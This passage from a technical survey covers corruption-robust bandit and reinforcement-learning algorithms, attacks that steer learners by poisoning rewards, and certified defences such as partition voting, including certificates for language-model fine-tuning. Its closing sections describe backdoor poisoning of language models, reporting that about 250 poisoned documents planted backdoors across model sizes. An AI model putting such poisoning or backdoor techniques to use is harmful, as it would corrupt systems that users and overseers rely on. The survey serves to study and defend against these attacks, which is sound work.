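4. If the chosen layer has no arms left, the learner plays an arm from the fastest layer that still has one.

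With a million rounds, there are about 20 layers. Layer 10 runs about once every 1,024 rounds, so if the total corruption is 1,000, about one unit of it falls in the rounds when that layer runs.

Suppose one arm gives a reward of 1 and the other 0, and an adversary swaps these rewards in the first 1,000 rounds. Layers 1 and 2 run in about 500 and 250 of those rounds, enough for both to drop the good arm. Layer 3 runs in only about 125, too few to drop either arm. The rest of its data are clean, and by about round 4,400 it has enough to drop the bad arm. That leaves layers 1 and 2 with no arms, so the learner follows layer 3. It has lost about 3,900 in reward, whereas plain elimination would have lost almost a million.

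The correction takes longer when the gap is small. A layer needs about ln T/Δ² plays to drop a bad arm, and the layer that is sure to be reliable runs in only about one round in C. The learner may therefore play the bad arm for C·ln T/Δ² rounds and lose Δ in each. With K arms and logarithms left out, the full bound is

KC · Σ_a 1/Δ_a,

where Δ_a is the gap of arm a and the sum leaves out the best arm. Lykouris and colleagues also prove a finer version, in which each arm's term depends only on the corruption of that arm and of the best one. Bots that tamper with one unpopular ad do not increase the terms for the other ads.

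### Re-estimating every arm

Gupta and colleagues' algorithm never permanently drops an arm, which keeps its guarantee from multiplying C by 1/Δ_a. It works in epochs, each about four times as long as the last. At the start of an epoch, the learner estimates every arm's gap using only data from the previous epoch. It then plays each arm about 1/gap² times, in random order, so that an arm that looks poor still gets a few plays.

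If the adversary spends C_m units in an epoch of N_m rounds, it can shift an arm's average by at most about 2C_m/N_m. A thousand units could shift an average by 0.2 in an epoch of 10,000 rounds, but by only 0.002 in an epoch of a million. Because the learner discards old data, the effect of early corruption also fades. The regret, again without logarithms, is

KC + Σ_a 1/Δ_a.

For two arms with a gap of 0.1 and C = 1,000, this gives about 2,010, compared with 20,000 for the layered algorithm.

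The factor K is a weakness of the algorithm itself, not an artefact of the proof. Suppose one of K arms gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0, and the adversary changes the good arm's reward to 0 throughout one epoch of about C rounds. All arms now look equally good, so in the next epoch the learner plays each of them about C times and loses about (K − 1)C in reward. With 20 ads and C = 1,000, the loss is about 19,000.

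### Weighting observations by uncertainty

Elimination and repeated sampling both require the learner to play the same action many times. This isn't possible in linear contextual bandits, where the available actions change from round toround, for example because each visitor qualifies for different ads. Instead, the learner estimates the d reward weights by regression on all past data and picks the action with the highest estimated reward plus a bonus for uncertainty. Uncertainty measures how little information the past data contain about an action. If an ad shares no features with the others, its uncertainty after n showings is about 1/√(n + 1).

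An observation of an unfamiliar action has a large influence on the regression, so an adversary gains most by corrupting those. He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, therefore give each observation the weight

min(1, α/uncertainty).

One unit of corruption then adds at most about α to the error in the estimates, and the whole budget C adds at most αC. If α = √d/C, the total is at most √d, which is about as much as ordinary noise adds.

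With 25 features and C = 100, α is 0.05. The first record for an unfamiliar ad counts for a twentieth of a normal observation, and the weight rises to 1 after about 760 showings. The learner is slower to rely on data about new ads, but its regret against a strong adversary is only of order d√T + dC. An earlier algorithm had a bound of d√T + dC√T. Over a million rounds, the newer bound is 27,500 and the earlier one is about 2.5 million, which is more than the learner could lose.

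### Choosing among assumed budgets

Wei and colleagues convert an algorithm that needs to know the corruption budget C into one that does not. They run several copies of the original algorithm, each assuming a different budget, and compare the copies' rewards. The method works for both bandits and episodic reinforcement learning because it does not depend on the original algorithm's internal details.

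With T = 1,000,000 rounds, and ignoring constants, the assumed budgets start near √T, at 1,024, and double each time to 2,048, 4,096 and so on. The learner runs the first copy in about half the rounds, the second in a quarter and the third in an eighth. Each copy is exposed only to its share of the corruption, so it needs to tolerate only that share of its assumed budget, which is 512 units for every copy.

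If the true total is 3,000, the third copy receives about 375 units of corruption, and its guarantee holds. The first receives about 1,500, three times what it can handle. If its average reward falls clearly below the third copy's, then 1,024 was too low, so the learner discards that copy and restarts with 2,048 as the smallest assumption. If the first copy earns about as much as the third despite the corruption, the learner keeps it. The combined regret exceeds that of an algorithm given the true C by only logarithmic factors.

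### What it costs not to know the budget

When a theorem requires the learner to be given the corruption budget C, the guarantee no longer applies if C is set below the actual amount of corruption. Setting C too high makes the learner sacrifice performance to guard against corruption that did not occur.

A budget of about √T raises the regret bound by only a constant factor if the clean regret is already of order √T. For a million rounds, setting C = √T in an algorithm with regret √T + C raises its bound from 1,000 to 2,000 and covers every attack of up to 1,000 units. He et al. use this method when C is unknown. It is less attractive when the best arm is clearly better than the others, because it raises the clean regret from order ln T to order √T.

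When C exceeds √T, the extra regret from not knowing C depends on whether the adversary sees the learner's action before corrupting the data. Against a weak adversary, which does not see the action, the method of Wei and colleagues has regret of order √T + C for any C, the same as if the learner knew C. He and colleagues prove that no such guarantee is possible for linear contextual bandits against a strong adversary, which does see the action. If an algorithm does not know C and has near-optimal regret on clean data, a strong adversary with a budget of order √T can make its regret proportional to T.

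A learner with low regret on clean data can't often try actions that look poor, so a strong adversary can hide a good action by corrupting only those few trials. A learner that accepted a clean regret of T^0.75 over T rounds, or about 32,000 in a million rounds, could try such actions more often. He and colleagues note that its regret under corruption might then grow more slowly than T.

Suppose there are 10 features, a million rounds and C = 2,000. Against a strong adversary, a learner that knows C has a bound of about 30,000, but one that does not know C and performs near-optimally on clean data has no useful guarantee. A platform facing bots that see the page before acting therefore needs a defensible estimate of C, even if it would not need one against a weaker attacker.

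Adapting to an unknown C also increases regret in simulations. *Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2021) reports averages over ten runs of an algorithm that is not given C. With no corruption, it had higher regret than two standard algorithms. When C was 180 or more, it did much better than the other baselines and only slightly worse than a version that was given C.

### Four bounds for episodic learning

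Bounds for corrupted episodes improved quickly between 2019 and 2021. Wei and colleagues compare them for problems with few states and actions. The reward in each of the T episodes is at most 1, so the learner can't lose more than T, and a bound above T gives no information. The table shows four bounds for a million episodes, ignoring constants, logarithms and all other factors.

| Bound | C = 10 | C = 300 | C = 2,000 | C = 100,000 |
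|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1 + C)√T + C² | 11,100 | 391,000 | more than T | more than T |
| √T + C² | 1,100 | 91,000 | more than T | more than T |
| √((1 + C)T) | 3,300 | 17,300 | 44,700 | 316,000 |
| √T + C | 1,010 | 1,300 | 3,000 | 101,000 |

The first bound comes from the episodic paper by Lykouris and colleagues, which extends the layered bandit algorithm. A layer that runs in one episode out of C takes C times as long to learn, so C multiplies √T. The bound reaches a million at C ≈ 618, when the adversary has corrupted only 0.06% of the episodes.

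The extension was difficult because simple elimination fails in long episodes. With 5 possible doses at each of 20 visits, a learner that chooses evenly among the doses it has not ruled out would follow any particular sequence about once in 95 trillion episodes. Lykouris and colleagues prove that the regret of such a method can grow exponentially with the length of the episode. Their algorithm instead combines elimination with optimism, which means favouring actions that might still be very good.

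Chen and colleagues obtained the second bound by treating every policy as an arm and re-estimating all of them, as Gupta and colleagues do for bandits. If the transitions are too corrupt for an estimation stage to finish, the learner repeats it. The bound is useful up to C ≈ 1,000, but the algorithm is impractical because there are too many policies to estimate. With 10 patient conditions, 5 doses and 20 visits, there are 5^200 policies, or about 10^140.

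Wei and colleagues attribute the third bound to other work from 2021. It never exceeds T by much, even when the adversary corrupts every episode, but the second bound is lower when C is below about 100. The fourth bound is Wei and colleagues' own. They also prove a version that replaces √T with 1/Δ when 1/Δ is smaller, where Δ is the gap between the best policy and the second best. If Δ = 0.01, the bound for C = 300 falls from 1,300 to 400.

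Because these papers measure C in different units, the same attack can belong in a different column for each row.

#### Restoring the missing factors

The factors that a summary leaves out can be larger than the difference between two bounds. For S states and A actions, the algorithm that Wei and colleagues copy has regret

√(SAT) + S²A + SA·C,

multiplied by powers of the episode length H and of logarithms. With 10 conditions and 5 doses, SA is 50. At C = 300, the formula gives 7,071 + 500 + 15,000, or about 22,600, instead of the 1,300 in the table, even before the powers of H. It reaches a million at C ≈ 20,000, or 2% of the episodes if each corrupted episode adds 1 to C.

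Numerical constants can matter even more. For two arms with a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, the explicit constants in Gupta and colleagues' proof give a regret bound of more than 2 billion, but a learner that always played the worse arm would lose only 100,000. They chose these constants to keep the proof simple, so the bound shows how regret grows with C and T but does not predict the loss in a particular case.

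### Losses that no algorithm can avoid

An upper bound applies to one algorithm, while a lower bound applies to every algorithm in some class. If the two match, a better algorithm in that class could improve only constant and logarithmic factors. If they do not, a large upper bound may mean only that nobody has found a better algorithm or proof.

For a learner scored on clean rewards, the coin-tossing adversary forces a loss of at least C, whatever the algorithm. The same argument works for episodes of H steps. Suppose the learner starts each episode by choosing between two actions, and the good one gives a reward of 1 at every step while the other gives 0. In each of the first 2C episodes, the adversary tosses a coin and swaps the two outcomes if it lands heads, so it corrupts C episodes on average. The learner can't tell from what it observes which action is good, so for at least one of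 the two possible good actions, it loses at least CH. With 300 corrupted episodes of 20 steps, that is a loss of at least 6,000.

When the reward per episode is at most 1, C corrupted episodes cause an unavoidable loss of order C, so the corruption term in √T + C has the best possible form. Wei and colleagues credit this general lower bound to Wu and others (2021). For linear bandits under strong corruption, the unavoidable loss is of order dC, which He and colleagues' algorithm matches up to logarithmic factors.

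If the learner is scored on the altered rewards, the lower bound in Lykouris and colleagues' bandit paper applies only to algorithms with regret of order ln T on clean data. For some values of C, such an algorithm must lose on the order of C with constant probability, even if the corruption is known to be either zero or exactly C.

On clean data, such an algorithm plays the arm that looks worse only about ln T/Δ² times, so there are some long stretches in which it hardly plays that arm. The adversary makes the best arm look worse until such a stretch begins, then stops corrupting the data. The learner keeps playing the wrong arm, losing Δ in every round, and rarely plays the best arm, so it gets little data that could correct its mistake. An algorithm that played the worse-looking arm more often would be harder to mislead but would have higher regret on clean data.

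### Clean rewards or altered rewards

Some bounds grow only with √C, which seems to contradict the unavoidable loss of C. They measure regret on the altered rewards. The best known is for the algorithm that Zimmert and Seldin introduced in *Tsallis-INF* (2018). Ito (2021), in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems*, gives its average regret against a weak adversary as being of order

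K ln T/Δ + √(C · K ln T/Δ),

where Δ is the smallest gap. The algorithm does not need to know C.

The example of the two ads shows why loss can grow in proportion to C when measured on clean rewards but only to √C when measured on altered rewards. An adversary can make the ads look identical by changing the click rate by 0.02 on each page view, so a budget of 1,000 lasts for 50,000 page views. If the adversary changes only the data, a platform that shows the worse ad throughout this period loses 0.02 genuine clicks per page view, or 1,000 in total. On the altered rewards, the two ads are equally good during those page views, so choosing either one loses nothing on average. The remaining loss comes from chance variation, which can mislead the learner by about √(2 × 50,000), or 316. Quadrupling the budget raises the loss on clean rewards to 4,000 but only doubles the loss on altered rewards.

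Ito shows that regret on the altered rewards and regret on the clean rewards can differ by at most 2C. For the two ads and C = 1,000, Zimmert and Seldin's bound is about 2,560 on the altered rewards, ignoring constants, so it implies at most about 4,560 on the clean ones. In general, a bound of √(CX) + X on the altered rewards implies a bound of order C + X on the clean rewards. Zimmert and Seldin's bound therefore gives C + K ln T/Δ on the clean rewards, without the factor K that multiplies C in Gupta and colleagues' result. However, a bound of C + X on the clean rewards does not imply a bound that grows only with √C on the altered ones.

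Ito's own results concern prediction with expert advice, in which the learner sees the losses of all options after each choice. For N experts, he proves that the best possible regret on altered losses is of order

ln N/Δ + √(C ln N/Δ).

Earlier work proved a bound of ln N/Δ + C for the same algorithm on clean losses. Ito's result is stronger because it implies this bound but does not follow from it. But the earlier bound is the best possible when the learner is scored on clean losses.

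He suggests choosing the benchmark according to what the adversary changes. If a forecaster's predictions are themselves corrupted before anyone uses them, the user suffers the altered losses. If only the learner's record of the results is false, the clean losses matter. Gupta and colleagues also consider a benchmark that leaves out every corrupted round, as a platform might do if it refunds advertisers for all activity during an attack. The unavoidable loss under this benchmark is still of order C.

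Published comparisons sometimes convert bounds from one benchmark to another. Wei and colleagues list one result for corrupted rewards as G + C, where G measures the difficulty of the clean problem. The original paper defines regret differently and reports G + √(GC). Copying the second formula into a table of clean-reward bounds would make that algorithm look far more robust than the others.

#### Average loss and loss in a single run

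Zimmert and Seldin's √C bound is compatible with the lower bound of order C on altered rewards because it limits the average regret against a fixed arm, while the lower bound concerns what happens with constant probability. When rewards change over time, a learner can do better than every fixed arm in some runs, which makes its regret negative. Lykouris and colleagues warn that these runs can offset others with large losses, so the average looks small. They therefore prefer bounds that hold with high probability, which suit a platform that runs its algorithm only once.

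### A checklist for reading a theorem

- **Unit:** Convert your estimate of the attack into the theorem's definition of C, and check whether T counts rounds, episodes or steps.
- **Timing:** Find out whether the adversary acts before or after seeing the learner's action, and compare this with what a real attacker could see.
- **Knowledge of C:** If C is an input, decide what value you could defend and what would happen if the attacker exceeded it.
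- **Size:** Put your own numbers into the bound, including the factors for states, actions, features, episode length and gaps. If the result exceeds the largest possible loss, the theorem gives no protection at that budget.
- **Benchmark:** Check whether regret is measured on clean or altered rewards, and add up to 2C when converting a weak-adversary bound from one to the other.
- **Probability:** Check whether the bound covers the average loss or holds with high probability in a single run.
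- **Lower bound:** Compare the bound with the best possible one for the same adversary, unit and benchmark.
- **Computation:** Make sure that the algorithm can run at the size you need, since some of the best bounds belong to algorithms that cannot.

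## Testing a budget with attacks and certificates

Attacks and certificates can both test a corruption budget stated for a particular learner. If an attack succeeds by altering 500 samples, the learner cannot tolerate a budget of 500. If a certificate covers 29 samples, no attack within that budget can change the prediction. Whether the learner can tolerate budgets from 30 to 499 is unknown, because a better attack might need fewer samples and a better proof might cover more.

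An attack can be compared with a certificate only if both apply to the same learner, count corruption in the same unit and use the same definition of success. Both must also assume that the adversary has the same knowledge of the data.

### The cost of steering a bandit algorithm

Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, studied a strong adversary that sees the chosen arm and its clean reward before deciding what reward to report. The adversary tries to make the learner play one inferior arm, the target, in almost every round. Against two common algorithms, it can do this with a total change to the rewards that grows only as log T, where T is the number of rounds.

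The attacker lowers the rewards of every arm except the target. Those arms then look inferior, so a learner with logarithmic regret plays them only about log T times, and the attacker has to act only in those rounds. Raising the target arm's reward would also work, but the total change would grow in proportion to T, because the learner plays that arm in nearly every round.

Suppose a site recommends one of two restaurants in each round, and their average ratings are 0.8 and 0.5. It uses an upper-confidence-bound (UCB) algorithm, which recommends the restaurant with the higher score. A restaurant's score in round t is its average rating so far plus √(8 ln t/n), where n is the number of times the site has recommended it. If an attacker lowers every rating of the better restaurant by 0.4, the site recommends it only about 9,000 times in a million rounds. The attacker changes ratings by a total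 of about 3,600 points, and the site loses about 297,000 points compared with always recommending the better restaurant. With a thousand times as many rounds, the attacker's total would not double.

Lowering the other arms' rewards by a fixed amount works only if that amount exceeds the largest gap between any of those arms and the target, which is 0.3 here. The attacker in the paper does not know the gaps, so it estimates them from the clean rewards it intercepts. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) presents an attack that requires no knowledge of the gaps or the learner's algorithm and works against any learner with logarithmic regret. In simulations of 100,000 rounds, it needed much more corruption than a dedicated attack when the learner was UCB, but only slightly more when the learner was ε-greedy, which explores at random with a shrinking probability.

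#### What the logarithmic cost assumes

The results do not apply to a weak adversary, and they assume that the victim has logarithmic regret on clean data. A learner designed to tolerate corruption is harder to steer. If the algorithm in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* were set to tolerate a budget of 3,600, its regret bound for the two restaurants would be about 8,400, ignoring constants and most logarithms.

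Neither paper limits the size of a single change, which can further reduce the total change an attack needs. Jun and colleagues show that if the attacker knows T in advance, the total change needed against UCB grows only as √(log T). With their constants and a million rounds, the attacker pushes every non-target arm's average reward about 11 standard deviations below the target's, and the learner plays each of those arms at most three times. A learner that clips implausible rewards would force the attacker to make smaller changes in more rounds.

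Clipping does not stop the attack. In *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*, Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2021) kept all rewards between 0 and 1 and had the attacker report 0 whenever the learner played any arm but the target. The attack still needs total corruption only on the order of log T. In the two-restaurant example, the site recommends the better restaurant about 420 times and the attacker removes about 340 units of rating. That is less than a tenth of the earlier total, because a restaurant rated 0 looks much worse than one rated 0.4 and the site tries it less often. The attack becomes harder when the target arm has a very low average reward, since the other arms can't look much worse.

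Rangi and colleagues also proved that, once t is large enough, UCB plays every arm at least ln(t/2) times by round t, whatever rewards it receives. For a million rounds, that is 13 plays per arm. An attacker whose total corruption grows more slowly than log T therefore cannot shift any arm's average reward by much in the long run, and UCB's regret stays well below T.

For large T, the budget the attack needs and the budget the theorem covers both grow roughly as log T, but at a given T the two can be far apart. With two arms and a million rounds, one version of the theorem covers a total of about 3.7 units and gives regret of order T^0.75, with an unspecified constant, while the attack on the restaurant site needs 340 units.

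A learner can avoid this limit if it can verify some rewards through a secure channel or an audit. On the order of log T checks are enough to restore logarithmic regret, however much the attacker corrupts, and Rangi and colleagues prove that no learner can do this with fewer. With a limit of B checks, they obtained regret of order min(C, T/√B) against a weak adversary. For a million rounds and 10,000 checks, the regret would stay near 10,000, ignoring other factors, even if the total corruption C were 100,000.

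#### Attacks on stored data

An attacker can also alter a stored batch of rewards before the learner's next update. Liu and Shroff consider a news site that collects clicks all day and updates its algorithm at night. They simulated 1,000 such attacks, each with five arms and 1,000 rounds, and all succeeded. The changes were less than 10% of the size of the original rewards for ε-greedy, less than 5% for Thompson sampling (which picks arms by sampling from its current probability distributions for their average rewards) and less than 2% for UCB.

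These percentages are ratios of root-sum-of-squares values, so 2% does not mean that the attacker altered 2% of the records. The criterion for success was also weaker than for the attacks described above, because the attacker only had to make the learner choose the target arm in the next round with a probability of at least 95%.

### Steering a learner that plans ahead

In an episodic problem, the value of an action includes later rewards, which the attacker may be unable to change with a small budget. *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two states, A and B, and two steps per episode. At each step, the learner can stay where it is or switch to the other state. Staying gives a reward of 0.25 in A and 0.6 in B, and switching always gives a reward of 1.

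The attacker wants the learner always to stay. It may falsify a reward only when the learner switches, because falsifying the rewards for staying would take a total corruption proportional to T. The false reward must lie between 0 and 1. From state A, staying twice gives a total reward of 0.5. If the learner switches to B and then stays there, the attacker can cut the first reward to 0 but cannot change the second, which is 0.6. Switching therefore still looks better to the learner, however large the attacker's budget.

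Tampering only with actions also fails. If the attacker changes a switch to a stay, the learner earns 0.25 twice, the same as if it had obeyed, so it has no reason to prefer obeying.

The attacker succeeds if it can change both actions and rewards. When the learner tries to switch, the attacker makes it stay and reports a reward of 0. Trying to switch at the first step then yields 0.25 over the episode, compared with 0.5 for staying. This attack works in any episodic problem with positive average rewards, and the attacker doesn't need to know the rewards or transitions. Against a learner whose clean regret is of order √T, the number of redirected actions and the total change to rewards are both of order √T, or about 1,000 for a million episodes, before other factors.

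No attack can succeed against every such learner with a budget C that grows more slowly than √T. Chen and colleagues' algorithm has regret of order √T + C² when the adversary sees its actions. Under such a budget, this regret grows more slowly than T, so the attack fails.

If rewards are unbounded, the attacker can succeed without changing the actions. If it reports a reward of −1 for switching, the total reward for switching and then staying becomes −0.4, which is worse than 0.5. The total change is again of order √T.

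| Problem | What the attacker changes | Rewards limited? | Total change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Rewards | No | Order of log T, or less if T is known |
| Bandit | Rewards | Yes | Order of log T |
| Episodes | Rewards | No | Order of √T |
| Episodes | Rewards or actions, but not both | Yes | Sometimes impossible |
| Episodes | Rewards and actions | Yes | Order of √T |

The table assumes an attacker that sees each action, and learners whose regret is of order log T for bandits and √T for episodes. The impossible cases also depend on the rule that the attacker never tampers with an obedient action. If every episode began in state A, an obedient learner would never reach B. The attacker could then cut the 0.6 too, and would need to do so only in the few episodes when the learner disobeyed.

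#### A test for whether an attack is possible

*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) turns this reasoning into a test that a computer can run. The test applies to linear decision processes, which extend linear bandits to episodes with several steps. In these processes, both rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of features. Given a target policy, the test searches for false reward weights that make the target action better than every alternative in each state the policy visits. The weights must leave the target policy's own rewards unchanged and stay within a size limit.

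The test computes the largest margin by which the target can win. If the margin is positive, an attacker can steer any learner with sublinear regret, using a total change that grows more slowly than T. Otherwise, at least one standard, non-robust algorithm resists every such attack. In the two-state example of Rangi and colleagues, the margin is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1.

Shared features can protect a learner without any special defence. Suppose the features of ad B are halfway between those of ads A and C. Under any weights, B's reward is then the average of A's and C's, so B can never be strictly the best. But this protects only against an attacker trying to promote B, and another ad might be easy to promote.

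Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tried the test on three simulated control tasks (Half-Cheetah, MountainCar and Pendulum), using linear features learned by a neural network. They collected 100 cases that tested as vulnerable and 100 that tested as robust. In the vulnerable cases, the learner adopted the attacker's policy 97% to 100% of the time, depending on the task. In the robust cases, the attack failed 88% to 93% of the time, so up to 12% of the "robust" verdicts were wrong. The verdict applies to the learned features, not the task itself, so the same task could be vulnerable after one training run and robust after another.

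### Bounding the average loss

Failed attacks do not prove that a learner is safe, because someone may find a better attack. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) bounds the damage from every attack of a given size. In its setting, an attacker adds εn poisoned examples to n clean ones. The defender discards any example outside a fixed set F of plausible ones, then chooses the model θ with the lowest total loss on the rest.

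If the defender's filter keeps all the clean examples, the trained model's average loss on them is at most

min over θ of [clean loss of θ + ε · (largest loss of θ on any example in F)].

The trained model's total loss on the combined data is no higher than that of any other model θ, because training minimizes this total. The poison adds at most ε times θ's worst loss on a plausible example to θ's total. Losses can't be negative, so the trained model's clean loss is no greater than its total loss. For example, if some model has a clean loss of 0.05 and a loss of at most 2 on any plausible example, then with 3% poison the trained model's clean loss is at most 0.05 + 0.03 × 2 = 0.11.

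The calculation also produces an attack. While searching for the best θ, the defender finds the most damaging plausible example at each step, and these examples form a candidate poison set. If that attack does nearly as much damage as the bound allows, the worst possible damage is known almost exactly. The method showed that a classifier for handwritten ones and sevens was hard to poison when defended by a simple filter. For a classifier of film reviews, 3% poisoned data raised the test error from 12% to 23%.

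However, a bound on average loss does not protect any particular prediction.

### Certifying one prediction by a vote

Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi proposed a defence in 2020, deep partition aggregation, that certifies predictions individually:

1. Split the training data into separate parts, using a rule that looks only at each sample's own content, so that adding one sample does not move the others.
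2. Train one model on each part, with all random choices fixed in advance.
3. For a new input, let every model vote and output the answer with the most votes.
4. Assume that one altered sample gives the attacker full control of the model trained on it.

Adding or deleting a sample affects one part of the training data, so it changes at most one model's vote. Suppose there are 250 models, of which 150 vote to approve a loan, 90 to reject it and 10 to refer it to a manager. The attacker does best by turning approvals into rejections, and each change cuts approval's lead of 60 by two. Approval still leads by 121 to 119 after 29 changes, but one more ties the vote at 120 each, and the tie-breaking rule then decides the result.

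The general condition, as Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, state it, is

V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1,

where V₁ and V₂ are the votes for the top two answers and k is the number of changes the prediction can withstand. A lead of 60 gives k = 29, or 30 if ties go to approval.

Here, k counts additions and deletions. Replacing a record deletes one sample and adds another, possibly in a different part, so it can change two votes. The certificate for 29 changes therefore covers only 14 replaced records.

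The certificate holds even if the file the bank received is already corrupted. If that file differs from the clean one by at most 29 additions and deletions, the clean file would have led to the same decision, though that decision could still be wrong.

Different inputs have different certificates. An application decided by 126 votes to 124 has k = 0, while a unanimous vote gives k = 124. k can never exceed about half the number of models. Adding models raises this limit, but each model then learns from less data and makes more mistakes, which narrows the voting margins.

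### The lethal dose conjecture

In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjectured that if an accurate prediction needs at least n clean samples, no defence can tolerate more than on the order of N/n poisoned samples in a dataset of N.

Suppose a rare diagnosis appears in about 50 of 50,000 patient records (0.1%), and no other record helps a learner recognise it. A learner needs about 1,000 records to expect to see one case, so n is about 1,000 and N/n is about 50. An attacker who adds 50 copies of these cases with the wrong label leaves the learner with equal evidence for both answers.

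Partition voting achieves a tolerance of this order. If n samples are enough for one accurate model, the defender can train N/n such models, and the vote withstands changes to a fixed share of the models. Proving that no other defence does much better is harder. Wang, Levine and Feizi proved this for several idealised problems, including memorising individual cases as in the example, but not in general.

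If the conjecture is true, the way to strengthen a defence is to find models that learn from fewer examples. The same paper reports that better data augmentation, which creates altered copies of training images, doubled the certified robustness of partition voting on CIFAR-10, a set of everyday photographs, and tripled it on a set of German traffic signs. Accuracy did not fall on either set.

### Whole trajectories or single transitions

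In offline reinforcement learning, the training set consists of trajectories, one per episode, and each trajectory is a series of transitions from one state to the next. *COPA* (2022) gave the first certificates for general offline algorithms and measures the budget in poisoned trajectories. It divides the trajectories into parts, trains a policy on each part and chooses each action by a vote among the policies.

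The method offers two kinds of certificate. The first gives the number of trajectories that can be poisoned without changing the action in a given state. The second gives a lower bound on the total reward of an episode. It is harder to compute because a single changed action can lead to states that the clean policy would never have reached, and the bound must hold on all of these paths.

In the clinical trial with 10,000 patients and 20 visits each, a certificate for 30 trajectories covers an attacker that rewrites all 600 visits of 30 patients, but not one that alters a single visit for each of 31 patients. The certificate therefore tolerates changes to 0.3% of the patients. This amounts to 0.3% of the visits if the attacker changes every visit of those patients, but only 0.015% if it changes one visit per patient. A certificate for 30 transitions covers any 30 altered visits, which is enough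 to rewrite the complete record of one patient but not two.

*Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) provides certificates that count either corrupted trajectories or corrupted transitions, and links each unit to when the attack happens. An attacker who interferes during data collection can affect everything that follows in a trajectory, while one who edits the finished file can alter single transitions. A hospital that trusts the staff who collect its data but not the server that stores it would want the certificate that counts transitions. The defence certifies both individual actions and the expected total reward.

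### What certificates cost for language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. A certificate for the second token therefore no longer applies if an attacker changes the first. Ghitu and Wicker solve this by having all the models vote on each token before any of them goes on to the next. The whole passage is then certified against as much corruption as its least secure token is.

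Changing an answer is also different from forcing a particular one. Blocking every change is often unnecessary, since many alternative replies are harmless. In the loan example, an attacker needs only about 30 changes to overturn the approval. To make "refer to a manager" win, the attacker must take votes from both of the other answers, which requires at least 74 changes and leaves the vote at 84 to 83 to 83. The prediction therefore withstands up to 73 changes aimed at that outcome.

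In their largest test, Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 examples of software tool use among 500 copies of a billion-parameter model, giving each copy 100. For the median request, an attacker would have to alter at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the system call a particular wrong tool. This is almost the highest number that a vote among 500 copies can certify.

| Version | Accuracy | Median certificate | Time per answer on one GPU |
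|---|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 40% | None | 0.3 seconds |
| 500 copies, only the last three layers trained | 54% | 163 examples | About 25 seconds |
| 500 copies, all layers trained | 67% | 249 examples | 150 seconds |

The copies learn through small sets of added weights, so training took less than two hours on one graphics processor. Answering takes hundreds of times as much computation as it would with a single model, because every copy has to vote. Enough processors working in parallel could bring the time back to 0.3 seconds, but they would not reduce the total computation. The comparison with an untrained model does not show how much accuracy was lost by splitting the data. Measuring that loss would require a single model trained on all 50,000 examples.

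Certificates were much weaker for open-ended replies. Ghitu and Wicker trained 20 copies each of three models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, on human preferences between pairs of replies. Against one altered example, they certified the first token for 86% to 95% of prompts, and the certified opening averaged about six tokens. Against nine, the most that a vote among 20 copies can withstand, they certified the first token for only 10% to 46% of prompts, and the opening averaged half a token or less. A different voting method, with a run-off between the two leading tokens, raised the first-token range to 42% to 62%.

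Certificates against a specific harmful reply covered more tokens, averaging 20 to 25 with one altered example and 8 or 9 with nine. Certifying a batch of prompts together kept the average above 21 tokens even with nine altered examples. This assumes that the attacker has to divide one budget among all the prompts, so the result is less informative about an attacker who targets only one.

The same ensembles withstood a much larger practical attack. Ghitu and Wicker altered 10% of the preference data to try to insert chosen names and topics into replies. The attack succeeded in up to 49% of cases against a single model but in less than 6% against the ensemble. The proof covers nine altered examples, while an attack on a tenth of the dataset mostly failed, so the true tolerance could lie anywhere in a very wide range. A stronger attack could lower the upper end of that range.

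All these certificates cover only the data used in the final stage of training. If an attacker poisoned the original model before the copies were made, every copy would be poisoned too, and the vote would offer no protection.

Other methods certify a single training run and avoid the computation needed to train an ensemble. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025), for example, bounds how far altered data could move a model's parameters during training, and uses the same framework for poisoning, the removal of training data and differential privacy.

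## Poisoning language models: a count or a percentage

Researchers who poison language models in experiments have usually stated the attacker's budget as a percentage of the training data, like the contamination fraction in statistics. Experiments published since October 2025 suggest that for some attacks the number of poisoned documents matters far more than the percentage. In one of them, 250 documents of about 1,680 tokens each were enough to poison a model trained on 260 billion tokens. A budget of 0.1% of that training data would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same length.

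In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, most of it from the public web. In fine-tuning, it learns to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests from a much smaller set of examples. An attacker can poison the data used in either stage, and usually wants to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger.

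The best-known percentage comes from *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, in which Yiming Zhang and colleagues (2024) planted several backdoors by controlling 0.1% of the pretraining data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out that Zhang's group trained models of every size on the same number of tokens. Every model therefore received the same amount of poison, and the results could not show whether the percentage or the amount mattered. In fine-tuning, Alexander Wan and colleagues (2023) needed only 100 poisoned examples to make a model treat chosen phrases as negative, but early studies often reported only the ratio and did not test how success changed with the amount of clean data.

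### The same 250 documents in four sizes of model

Souly and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, the "Chinchilla-optimal" ratio, which makes good use of a fixed amount of computation. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. They ran every combination three times, training 72 models in total.

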